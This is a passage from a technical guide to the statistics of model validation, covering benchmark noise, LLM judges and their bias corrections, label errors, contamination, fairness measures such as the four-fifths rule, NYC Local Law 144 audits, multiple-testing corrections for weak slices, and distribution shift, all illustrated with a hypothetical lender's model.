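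Each kind of deviation has a variance, σ². For a test with *N* items, *V* prompt wordings, *M* judges and *R* runs of each combination, and leaving out two terms for temperature, the variance of the average score is

σ²(item)/*N* + σ²(prompt)/*V* + σ²(judge)/*M* + σ²(item × prompt)/*NV* + σ²(item × judge)/*NM* + σ²(prompt × judge)/*VM* + σ²(other)/*NVM* + σ²(rerun)/*NVMR*.

Adding items shrinks only the terms that are divided by *N*. With one prompt and one judge, the prompt, judge and prompt × judge terms stay at full size however many items the validator grades.

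The validator estimates the variances by running a small pilot, in which every judge grades every item under every wording, and fitting a mixed model to the results. They can then try other values of *N*, *V*, *M* and *R* in the formula to see which design reduces the error most for a given budget.

### Where to spend the effort

Messing applied the method to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, the non-profit that funded the work. The pilot used 141 responses from four language models. About 94% were safe, and the judges disagreed mainly about the rest. Differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and the item × judge and prompt × judge interactions added 16.7% and 12.4%. Differences between items within a hazard category contributed 20.8%, and prompt wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%.

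Using three prompts and three judges on the same 141 responses would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one prompt and one judge. Five prompts, three judges and eight runs would cut it by only about 5% more, at 120 times the cost. A validator who can't spend more could reduce the error by 9% by grading fewer responses with more judges. Three judges are too few to measure the spread between judges well, so the 43.8% is a rough figure. When Messing left out each judge in turn, the combined share of the three judge terms ranged from 68% to 83%.

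The result was nearly the opposite on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that has an answer key and needs no judge. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, and the prompt terms made up 2.7%. The best plan was to use every available question before varying the wording. At larger budgets, this had about half the error of using a single wording. Running each question three times was the worst use of the budget.

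The wordings must all mean the same thing, though. A fifth MMLU prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the responses ran too long and were cut off. Messing excluded that prompt. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%.

The judge that scores a model's answers isn't always the main source of error. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested whether further training had made two small models less safe, and found that most of the noise came from variation in the models' own answers. More questions would have helped more than a better judge. A validator therefore needs to run a pilot on their own task to find out where most of the noise comes from.

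Relying on one judge and one prompt also leaves a test open to gaming. Messing cites a developer that tried 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the best score. Even if all 27 were equally good, chance would make the top scorer look better than it was. Messing projects that, at a typical number of votes, this would inflate the best score by 10 points on the site's rating scale with human voters and by 41 with a single judge and prompt. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would reduce the 41 points to 7.

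### Judges that make the same mistakes

The lender's four judges reduced the total error to 1.28 points because their errors were independent. Real judge models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, *k* judges are worth

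*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent ones. This is the design effect for clusters again, with judges in place of borrowers. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to produce fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%.

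With that correlation, the lender's four judges would have a combined error of about 1.5 points instead of 1, and the total error would be 1.7 points. Adding more judges could not bring their combined error below 1.25 points. Kohli measured the correlation item by item, so it is only a rough guide to how strongly the errors in judges' overall scores are correlated. Messing's pilot would not reveal the error that judges share, because it measures disagreement between them.

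### Reliability and validity

Like a metric, a whole test can be reliable without being valid. Messing's method addresses only reliability, which here means that the result would be roughly the same with other items, prompts and judges. For example, a toxicity benchmark that omits coded hate speech can give a precise score and still fail to measure one form of toxicity.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents used for testing classifiers, reports that 92% of the documents carry an identification code added during litigation, and that the codes are related to the document categories. A classifier that uses only the codes is 69% accurate. This score might be perfectly reliable, but it is not evidence that the classifier can recognise a letter or an invoice.

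Averaging improves reliability because random errors partly cancel, but it does not reduce bias, which is error that tends to go in the same direction. The main sources of bias in a test are wrong reference answers, one-sided judges, questions the model has already seen, and cases unlike those the model will encounter in use.

### Wrong reference answers

Suppose 3% of the lender's records are wrong about who repaid, through clerical mistakes unrelated to the model. If the model's true accuracy is *a*, its expected score is 0.97*a* + 0.03(1 − *a*). A score of 85% then implies a true accuracy of 87.2%, which is outside the interval of 83.4% to 86.6%. Testing 20,000 borrowers would narrow the interval, but it would still be centered on about 85%.

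Label errors can also make a score too high if the training data has the same mistakes. The RVL-CDIP audit estimates that 10.5% of the labels are wrong. A model that put every document in its correct category would therefore score about 89.5%. A published score of 98.8% means that the model reproduces most of the wrong labels.

In physics, the errors have mostly made models look worse than they are. Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists check six benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026). One automatic grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6*P*/18, an equivalent expression. On HLE-Physics, a set of expert-written questions, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review.

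That rise probably overstates the effect of correcting the questions. The physicists reviewed only questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt, so they would have missed any question where the model's wrong answer matched a wrong answer key. The number of questions also fell from 202 to 116. Removing 86 questions on which the model scored zero would by itself raise the score from 47.3% to about 82%. CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, provides stronger evidence. The experts kept 49 of its 50 questions, repaired 29 of those, and used the same grading method before and after. The score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

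A few wrong labels matter most when models are nearly tied. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) examines systems that identify a word's meaning in a sentence. The best systems score within a point of one another, so the few per cent of labels that are wrong can determine their ranking.

Checking every label by hand takes a lot of work, and evaluators often copy old labels into new benchmarks without checking them. An easier way to find mistakes is to look for questions where the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models is odd. Land and Daniel M. (2026) built such a detector in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. Of the items it flagged, 81% had a wrong label or no objectively right answer, compared with 3% of the rest.

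### Correcting a judge with human grades

A judge model that is too lenient biases the score upwards, and its interval gives no hint of this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for it with a sample that people have graded as well. Let *q*₁ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of good answers it accepts, and *q*₀ its specificity, the share of bad answers it rejects. If the true share of good answers is *θ*, the judge is expected to accept

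*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀).

Solving for *θ* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists devised for imperfect medical tests:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

The lender's judge accepted 85% of 2,000 letters. Suppose people grade another 200 randomly chosen letters and find 164 good and 36 bad. The judge accepts 156 of the good ones and rejects 22 of the bad ones, so *q*₁ is 0.95 and *q*₀ is 0.61. The corrected score is 0.46/0.56, or 82%, which is below the uncorrected interval of 83.4% to 86.6%.

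Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a simpler correction that subtracts the judge's average error on the human-graded sample. Here the judge accepted 170 letters and people accepted 164, a difference of 3 points, so the corrected rate is 85% minus 3 points, which is again 82%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the PPI estimate. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's scores less weight when they predict the human scores poorly.

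| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 85% | 0.8 points, ignoring the bias |
| Rogan-Gladen | 82% | 3.9 points |
| PPI | 82% | 2.5 points |
| PPI++ | 82% | 2.2 points |
| The 200 human grades alone | 82% | 2.7 points |

With this judge, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than human grades alone. Lee and colleagues found the same for every judge they tried on Chatbot Arena, but on an easier benchmark one judge was accurate enough for the corrected score to be more precise.

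The Rogan-Gladen correction has an advantage when the lender reuses old human grades. Suppose a new version of the letter-writing model produces 95% good letters, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge will accept about 92% of the letters. Subtracting the old 3 points gives 89%, but the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the correct 95%.

Correcting a judge's scores with shared error rates fails if the judge's error rates differ between the tested models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but both judges were much worse at grading its answers than Qwen 2.5's. The raw scores from the two judges put Gemma 3 about 12 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 22 points behind with one judge and 33 with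 the other. The uncertainty intervals for these estimates all excluded zero. PPI++, with separate human grades for each model, got the direction right but made the gap about three times too large.

Fiedler recommends reporting *J* = *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 for each model. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. If *J* is low or differs between the models, the validator should weaken the claim.

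When the same judge grades a model before and after a change, and the judge's bias stays the same, it follows from the formula for *p* that the difference in raw scores is *J* times the real difference. Kaplan's argument that the bias cancels in such a comparison is therefore only partly true. The lender's judge has a *J* of 0.56, so a real improvement of 5 points would appear as 2.8 points. A comparison that needs only the direction of the change can do without a correction, but one that needs its size cannot.

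### Test questions in the training data

A score is also misleading if the model has already seen the test questions, a problem evaluators call contamination. The lender's validator can check for borrowers who appear in both the training and the test data, perhaps because they took out two loans. Checking for overlap is much harder when the model is a language model trained on large parts of the internet.

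Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, distinguish three ways that test answers can leak to a model. The model may have trained on them, it may look them up during the test, or the testing software may pass them to it by mistake. They examined nine test set-ups on a public leaderboard and could not rule out any of these routes for any set-up. They confirmed leaks in four, all through the testing software.

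They also tried to detect contamination from a model's behaviour. They paired 100 software bugs from a public benchmark with similar bugs outside it from the same projects, and asked GPT-4.1 which files needed changing. It named a correct file among its top three guesses for 71% of the benchmark bugs and 61% of the others. The interval for the 10-point gap runs from −3 to 23, so the gap may be due to chance. Even a clear gap would not have proved memorisation, since people had selected the benchmark's bugs for being well described.

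Researchers can also check for memorisation by correcting a benchmark's wrong labels. A model that has memorised the original answers should keep giving them, so its accuracy on the corrected items should fall.

Keeping test questions secret is more dependable than looking for leaks afterwards. In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on sequestered data, which their developers never receive. Organisations with unpublished data submit a dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme is still small, having begun with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page lists image-analysis tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

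Developers may be unwilling to share a model, and evaluators are unwilling to share their questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way around this that Google is trying with one of its Gemini models. The test runs in a secure computing environment where Google cannot see the questions and the evaluator cannot see the model's internal parameters.

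Keeping a test secret does not make it representative. NIST warns in its *FAQs* on AITE that models should not be expected to perform similarly on new data and tasks.

### People missing from the test

The lender's test leaves out everyone the lender refused, because a person who never had a loan has no repayment record. This is a standard problem in credit scoring. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out that accepted customers inevitably differ from applicants as a whole.

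Whether this matters depends on the target quantity. The 2,000 borrowers are roughly the right population if the lender keeps its present screening and uses the model only on people who pass, but not if the lender uses the model on every applicant.

Suppose 3,000 people applied and the lender accepted 2,000. The model is right about 1,700 of those and an unknown number of the other 1,000. Its accuracy on all applicants could be from 57%, if it is wrong about every refused person, to 90%, if it is right about all of them. With ten times as many applicants and the same proportions, the range would be just as wide.

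Lenders can try to narrow the range by inferring whether refused applicants would have repaid, a technique called reject inference. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) finds that using it to train better models is difficult and brings modest gains, and that correcting the evaluation is more promising. The paper uses a Bayesian method to extend ordinary accuracy measures to the biased sample, and estimates that using this method to decide how many applicants to accept would raise profits by about 8%. These methods still rest on assumptions about people whose repayment nobody has observed.

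A direct test requires lending to some of the people the lender would normally refuse. This costs money when they default, and the validator has to wait for the outcomes, but the sample can be small. Suppose the lender picks 100 of the 1,000 at random, gives them loans, and finds that the model was right about 70. Accuracy on all applicants is then two-thirds of 85% plus one-third of 70%, or 80%, with a standard error of 1.6 points. The lender can now report an interval of about 77% to 83% instead of a range of 57% to 90%.

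## Fairness and weak subgroups

A model that classifies 85% of borrowers correctly may still reject too many people in one group, or make most of its mistakes on one kind of applicant. To check for this, the validator splits the test data into groups, some of which, like the lender's group B, are small.

### Four measures of fairness

The simplest measures compare selection rates, the share of each group that receives the favourable decision. The model would approve 60% of group A and 48% of group B, so the selection-rate difference is 12 percentage points and the selection-rate ratio is 48/60, or 0.80. When the difference is zero and the ratio is 1, the model satisfies statistical parity.

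The difference and the ratio can give different impressions. Approval rates of 10% and 5% differ by only 5 points, but their ratio is 0.5. Approval rates of 98% and 90% have a ratio of 0.92, which looks reassuring, but the lender refuses the second group five times as often. Reporting the two rates as well is safest.

Neither measure takes account of who would repay. A lender could reach a ratio of 1 by choosing carefully in group A and at random in group B. Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who repaid. If *Ŷ* = 1 means that the model approves and *Y* = 1 that the person repaid, it requires

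P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, group A) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, group B).

Equalized odds adds the same condition for people who did not repay, *Y* = 0. Suppose the lender's records break down as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 1,330 of 1,900 (70%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Approved, among all | 1,140 of 1,900 (60%) | 48 of 100 (48%) |
| Approved, among those who repaid | 1,094 of 1,330 (82%) | 45 of 60 (75%) |
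| Approved, among those who did not | 46 of 570 (8.1%) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |

The equal-opportunity gap is 7 points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 18, so it may be due to chance. The selection-rate difference is 12 points, with an interval from 2 to 22, which excludes zero. The interval for the equal-opportunity gap is slightly wider because only 60 people in group B repaid.

Equal opportunity ignores loans to people who will default, although such loans may also harm the borrowers. Equalized odds covers both kinds of error but uses the repayment records without accounting for why people defaulted. If people in group B repaid less often because the lender charged them more interest, neither measure would reveal it.

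The choice of fairness measure depends on which error does the harm. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) applies this principle to hospital models. If a sepsis alarm misses more cases in one group, people in that group may die, so the paper compares missed-case rates between groups at a fixed alarm rate. Where doctors use a predicted probability of death to plan care, the paper prioritizes calibration, because the doctors rely on the number itself.

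### Why the measures conflict

Suppose the developers adjust the model until, in both groups, it approves 82% of the people who repay and 8% of those who do not. The model now satisfies equalized odds. But more people repay in group A, so it approves

0.70 × 0.82 + 0.30 × 0.08 = 59.8% of group A and
0.60 × 0.82 + 0.40 × 0.08 = 52.4% of group B.

In general, if the repayment rates are *r*_A and *r*_B, and the model approves a share *t* of those who repay and *f* of those who do not, the selection-rate difference is

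(*r*_A − *r*_B)(*t* − *f*).

This is zero only if the two groups repay equally often or the model cannot distinguish people who will repay from those who won't. Approved people would also repay at slightly different rates, about 96% in group A and 94% in group B.

The conflict between fairness measures is mathematical, so better engineering cannot remove it. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that calibration, equalized odds and statistical parity cannot all hold when groups succeed at different rates. The researchers then used 168,550 student records to test six ways of adjusting the output of a model that predicts which college students will finish. The adjustments moved errors from group to group without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them favoured groups that were already ahead, because the researchers' versions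 used group size to decide who was disadvantaged. A college could therefore see its measured gaps shrink while still missing struggling students in one group. A validator can guard against this by reporting each group's errors next to the fairness measure.

### The four-fifths line

US employment regulators have long used the four-fifths rule. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest rate of any group. The rule is not the legal definition of discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) as calling it "merely a rule of thumb".

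The lender's ratio is exactly 0.80, so the model passes, but only just. If it had approved 47 people in group B instead of 48, the ratio would have been 0.78. To find how far chance could have moved the ratio, the validator computes the standard error of its logarithm, which follows a bell curve more closely than the ratio does:

SE(log ratio) = √( (1 − *p*_B)/(*n*_B *p*_B) + (1 − *p*_A)/(*n*_A *p*_A) ),

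where *p* is a group's approval rate and *n* its size. The two terms are 0.0108 for group B and 0.0004 for group A, and the standard error is 0.106. Going 1.96 standard errors either side and converting back gives a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.98.

The interval excludes 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the lower approval rate in group B. But it extends well to both sides of 0.80, so the validator cannot tell whether the true ratio is above or below that threshold. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from group B, so testing more people from group A would hardly narrow the interval.

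The 0.80 threshold produces false alarms for smaller groups. If a lender approved 60% of applicants regardless of group, a group of 20 would still have an approval-rate ratio below 0.80 about one time in eight.

The law behind these comparisons has changed in 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that, since 21 July, the federal rules on equal access to credit no longer recognise disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. The doctrine survives for home loans under the Fair Housing Act and in some state laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). In employment, the EEOC plans to withdraw much of the guidance that contains the four-fifths rule, with final action projected for November 2026, according to National Law Review. A lender's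 legal duties therefore depend on the type of loan and the state, although the statistics used to compare groups do not.

### A test that adapts to the size of the group

A fixed threshold treats a group of 10 the same as a group of 10,000. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) replace it with a significance test of whether the difference in selection rate between a group and everyone else is zero. They choose the test based on how many people were approved and how many were refused, both inside and outside the group.

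If all four counts are at least 30, they use a Wald test, which divides the difference by its standard error. The lender's counts are 48, 52, 1,140 and 760, so it applies here. The difference of 12 points is 2.34 times its standard error of 5.1 points. The p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, is about 0.02. That is below the usual limit of 0.05, so the test detects a disparity.

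If any count is below 30, the disparity test is Bayesian, with a flat prior over the shares of the four sets. The test draws thousands of plausible combinations of shares from the posterior distribution and calculates the difference for each. It detects a disparity if the middle 95% of these differences excludes zero.

Suppose the model would approve 8 of the 20 applicants under 25 with no credit history (40%) and about 60% of everyone else. The ratio is 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold. But the Bayesian interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 38 points, which includes zero, so the test does not detect a disparity. The same method works for the selection-rate ratio and for equal opportunity. The validator would need the Bayesian version for the lender's equal-opportunity gap, because the model refused only 15 of the people in group B who repaid.

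Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a fixed limit of 10 points by retraining and testing a model on 20 random splits of COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants. For one small group, the fixed limit signalled unfairness in roughly half the splits, while their test gave the same answer every time. This consistency is weak evidence in the test's favour, since a test that can rarely detect anything in a small group will naturally be consistent. On a census dataset, the fixed limit missed a statistically significant gap of less than 10 points in one large group.

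They set the fixed limit at 10 points in these experiments, but elsewhere describe the four-fifths rule as a difference of 20 points. A 20-point difference is not the same as a ratio of 0.80. For example, approval rates of 20% and 10% differ by only 10 points but have a ratio of 0.5.

A significance test also doesn't show whether a gap is large enough to matter. With a million applicants in each group, a difference of 0.2 points would be significant. Someone has to decide how large a gap is acceptable as part of deciding whether to approve the model.

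### Groups too small to test

Some groups are so small that the test cannot detect a disparity however badly the model treats them. Suppose a lender refuses 90% of all applicants, and refuses every one of the *n* members of a group. With a flat prior, the probability that the group's true refusal rate is nevertheless 90% or lower is

0.9ⁿ⁺¹.

A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, and this probability falls to about 2.5% when *n* is 35. Ferrara and colleagues also report that where 90% of everyone is refused, even a group whose members are all refused needs at least 35 members before the test can find it disadvantaged.

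The limit is lower when refusals are less common. With an overall refusal rate of 40%, close to the invented lender's, a group of ten can show a disparity, but only if the lender refuses at least eight of them. Seven refusals would not be enough, even though 70% is far above 40%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) calls the region below the limit a "no-power zone".

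### When "not significant" is taken to mean "fair"

The main objection to significance tests is that people read "no significant disparity" as "no disparity". Some methods equate the two. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an auditor would have to reweight the observed cases to make every group's gap disappear. If a little reweighting is enough, the gaps are not significant, and the auditor issues a "certificate of fairness".

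A smaller test makes such a certificate easier to get, so a lender that wanted one would have a reason to collect less data about the group it might be harming. Suppose the lender's validator had tested only 25 people from group B and found the model would approve 12 of them, again 48%. The gap would still be 12 points, but its interval would run from −8 to 32 and include zero.

One response is to report the minimum detectable effect with every result. This is the smallest true gap that the test would detect with a set probability, usually 80%. At 80%, it is about 2.8 standard errors, which is 14 points with 100 people from group B and 28 points with 25. A reader who knows this will not take a non-significant result as evidence that there is no gap.

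Roy and colleagues show how much this changes an audit. They generated records for 12,000 artificial patients for each of 16 diseases, trained models to predict the disease, and compared error rates across 15 characteristics, such as age, income and race. They measured the largest equalized-odds gap between any two groups. Because the patients are synthetic, the results show how well the audit works but are not evidence about real hospitals.

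| Characteristic | Average gap | Minimum detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 0.51 | 0.29 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 0.27 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.19 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |

The average gap between age groups was 11 points, but the test could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. An audit that reported only significance would have cleared the models on age. The gap was larger for race than for food security but reached significance for fewer diseases, because the smallest of the five racial groups contained only about nine patients with the disease. For combinations of race and insurance, the minimum detectable gap was 102 points, more than the largest possible gap.

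These minimums are rough. Roy and colleagues calculate them as if both groups were the size of the smallest one, which makes them too high when the other group is larger. For example, gaps between patients with and without a disability averaged 0.095 and were significant for all 16 diseases, although the stated minimum was 0.17.

Another reply is to use an equivalence test, in which the validator starts by assuming that the gap is unacceptably large and needs evidence to conclude otherwise. Drug regulators use tests of this kind to approve generic medicines. If the largest acceptable gap is 5 points, the validator usually computes a 90% interval for the gap and declares the groups equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −5 and 5. The lender's interval runs from about 4 to 20 points, so the model fails. A smaller sample would widen the interval and make the model even less likely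 to pass, which gives the lender a reason to collect more data.

Equivalence tests need a lot of data. If the true gap were zero, the lender would need about 1,450 people from group B, alongside the 1,900 from group A, for an 80% chance of passing. For a very small group, perhaps no lender has enough records to tell whether the model is fair to its members.

Only more data reduces the uncertainty itself, and the validator can collect it where it is most useful. With 400 people from group B instead of 100, an observed ratio of 0.80 would have an interval from 0.72 to 0.89. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, built a chest X-ray test set of 1,757 images this way, drawing up to 35 positive examples of each of 11 labels from each of five racial groups instead of sampling patients in their natural proportions. A validator who does this has to weight the groups by their real shares when calculating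 overall accuracy.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 requires employers in New York City to have an independent auditor test automated hiring tools for bias every year, and to publish a summary. Under NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest one to get the selection-rate ratio, which the rule calls an impact ratio. For tools that score candidates, the auditor uses the share of each category that scored above the median instead of the selection rate. The rule sets no failing ratio and does not require intervals.

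The four-fifths rule's worked example shows why intervals matter. White men had the highest selection rate, with 215 of 412 selected. Among Native American or Alaska Native women, 7 of 17 were selected, a rate 0.79 times that of white men. Among Black men, 95 of 226 were selected, for a ratio of 0.81. Under the rule, only the ratio for Native American or Alaska Native women is evidence of adverse impact, because it is below 0.8.

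The rule does not account for the intervals, which give stronger evidence of a disparity for Black men, the category that passes, than for Native American women, which fails. The interval for Black men runs from 0.67 to 0.96 and excludes 1. The interval for Native American women runs from roughly 0.44 to 1.40, and selecting one more woman would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

Comparing each category with the most selected one adds another problem, because a small category can have the highest rate by chance. In the rule's example of a scoring tool, three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median, and their 75% rate tied for the highest. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the top rate would have been 100%, and every other category's ratio would have fallen by a quarter.

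Auditors may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they justify it and still publish the category's size and selection rate. In the first example, with about 2,600 applicants, an auditor could omit the ratios for three of the 14 combined categories, including the 17 Native American women. But the precision of a ratio depends on the number of people in the category, not on their share of the data. An auditor with 100,000 applicants may omit the ratio for a category of 1,900 people, even though that many people could support a precise ratio. In an audit of 200 applicants, the auditor must report the ratio for a category of only four people, because four is exactly 2%.

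Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. They cite an earlier study by Wright and colleagues, which found that 96% of 386 ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the 13 reports averaged about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 70% of reports with 30 ratios will contain at least one below 0.8.

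Many of the published ratios are hard to interpret for other reasons. In 54% of audits, some ratios were above 1, which is impossible under the rule's definition. This generally happened because auditors had chosen a different comparison group. A few audits used invented data, including scores from a random number generator. Employers can also share an audit based on pooled data, so readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

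The most common problem was missing information. In 83% of audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

*s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*).

Suppose the lender had another 40 borrowers whose group it did not know. If all 40 belonged to group B, that group's approval rate could be anywhere from 34% to 63%, and the ratio from 0.57 to 1.05. This range is wider than the sampling interval, and testing more people would not narrow it if the same share of records were incomplete. By this calculation, 70% of ratios in the audits that disclosed the number of missing records could have been below 0.8. Assuming that everyone missing belongs to one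 group is extreme. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assigned the missing applicants to groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

Enforcement of the law has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025. The city department responsible for the law had checked 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the department.

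Even the law's categories may need replacing, because they come from a federal form on which employers report the race and sex of their staff, and the EEOC (2026) proposed in July 2026 to end this reporting.

### Searching for weak slices

A model can also work badly for groups that no law defines, such as self-employed applicants with two existing loans. The validator can search the test data for such groups, or slices. IBM's FreaAI, which Ackerman and colleagues described in 2021, automates this search. It looks for slices of labelled test data that a person can describe in terms of the features and on which the model performs significantly worse than it does overall.

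The number of slices grows quickly. If the lender records ten features and divides each into four bands, there are 40 slices based on one feature and 720 based on two. Even if the model were equally accurate on all 760, testing each at the 5% level would produce about 38 false alarms on average. With only 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is already

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Real slices overlap, so their tests are not independent and the exact chance is different, but it is still much more than 5%.

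The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, so with 20 slices a p-value has to be below 0.0025. The chance of even one false alarm is then at most 5%. Holm's version keeps this guarantee but relaxes the limit after each p-value that passes. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/20, the next smallest below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the average share of false alarms among the flagged slices. The validator sorts the *m* p-values, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest is no more than 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and flags the slices with the *k* smallest p-values. Suppose the five smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. Without a correction, the validator would flag five slices. Bonferroni and Holm both flag two, and Benjamini-Hochberg flags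 three.

Benjamini-Hochberg is usually the better choice for a search, because a false alarm leads to some further checking, while a missed slice may harm people once the model is in use. Tang and colleagues add a tolerance, so an auditor flags a group only if there is evidence that its gap exceeds an agreed size. On COMPAS, they found that a model predicted reoffending significantly more often for African-American men under 25 than for defendants on average, and less often for white women.

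All these corrections make real weaknesses harder to detect, particularly in small subgroups, so running fewer tests helps. Sutariya and Petersen let the user set a minimum group size and a maximum number of features to combine. Their software compares each subgroup only with people who differ from it on every defining feature, rather than comparing every pair of subgroups, and applies Holm's correction. The drawback is that it compares women under 25, for example, only with men of 25 and over, so a difference could be due to age, sex or both. Ferrara and colleagues compare each group with everyone else.

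A significant difference in one measure may also have a simple cause. In the chest X-ray test, the model's specificity for the label "no finding" differed significantly between racial groups, but its ability to rank patients with that label above the others did not. The ROC curves for white and Black patients were similar, although the same cut-off fell at a different point on each. This suggests checking the cut-off before retraining the model.

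Corrections for multiple testing work only if the validator counts every slice examined. Sutariya and Petersen warn against looking through the results first and then testing only the groups that stand out. A validator who looks at 20 slices and tests only the one that looks bad has in effect run 20 tests, so the p-value needs a correction for all 20.

Cherian and Candès (2024) use the bootstrap to estimate how large the biggest estimation error across all the slices is likely to be, and make every interval wide enough to allow for it. All the intervals then contain their true values at once in about 95% of repetitions, so the validator can pick out the worst slice after seeing the results without invalidating its interval. For 20 independent slices, each interval extends about 3.0 standard errors either side instead of 1.96. The intervals can be narrower when slices overlap heavily, because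 the bootstrap accounts for the overlap.

### Confirming a weak slice on fresh data

The lowest-scoring slice in a search nearly always looks worse than it is. Suppose the model is exactly 85% accurate on each of 20 separate slices, with 50 borrowers in each. The standard error for each slice is 5 points, and the lowest of the 20 scores will be about 76% on average. A validator who retests the lowest-scoring slice on 50 new borrowers should expect about 85%. A slice that is truly weak will probably score low again.

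For this reason, the validator should confirm a suspect slice on borrowers who were not included in the search. The validator is then testing only one slice, so the ordinary 5% limit applies without correction. They could search half of the test data and keep the other half for confirmation, but a slice of 20 people would then have only about ten in each half. Collecting new cases from the suspect slice alone is better. With 200 new cases, the validator could measure an accuracy near 85% to within about 5 points. They should report the slice's accuracy on the new cases, because they singled out the original figure for being low.

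## Robustness and privacy

So far the validator has tested the model on applications as borrowers filled them in, all from one period in the lender's history. A robust model keeps working when those conditions change. The data may come from another year or region, the inputs may contain ordinary errors, or someone may choose inputs to make the model fail. For new data and ordinary errors, the validator can sample cases at random, count the failures and compute a confidence interval as before. An attacker does not choose inputs at random, so the results of attacks must be interpreted differently.

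### Data from another time or place

Suppose the 2,000 borrowers took out their loans in 2023. The validator then tests the model on 1,000 borrowers from 2024, and the model is right about 810 of them, or 81%. The two samples contain different people, so the formula for unpaired scores applies. The drop of 4 percentage points has a standard error of 1.5 points and a 95% interval from 1.1 to 6.9 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

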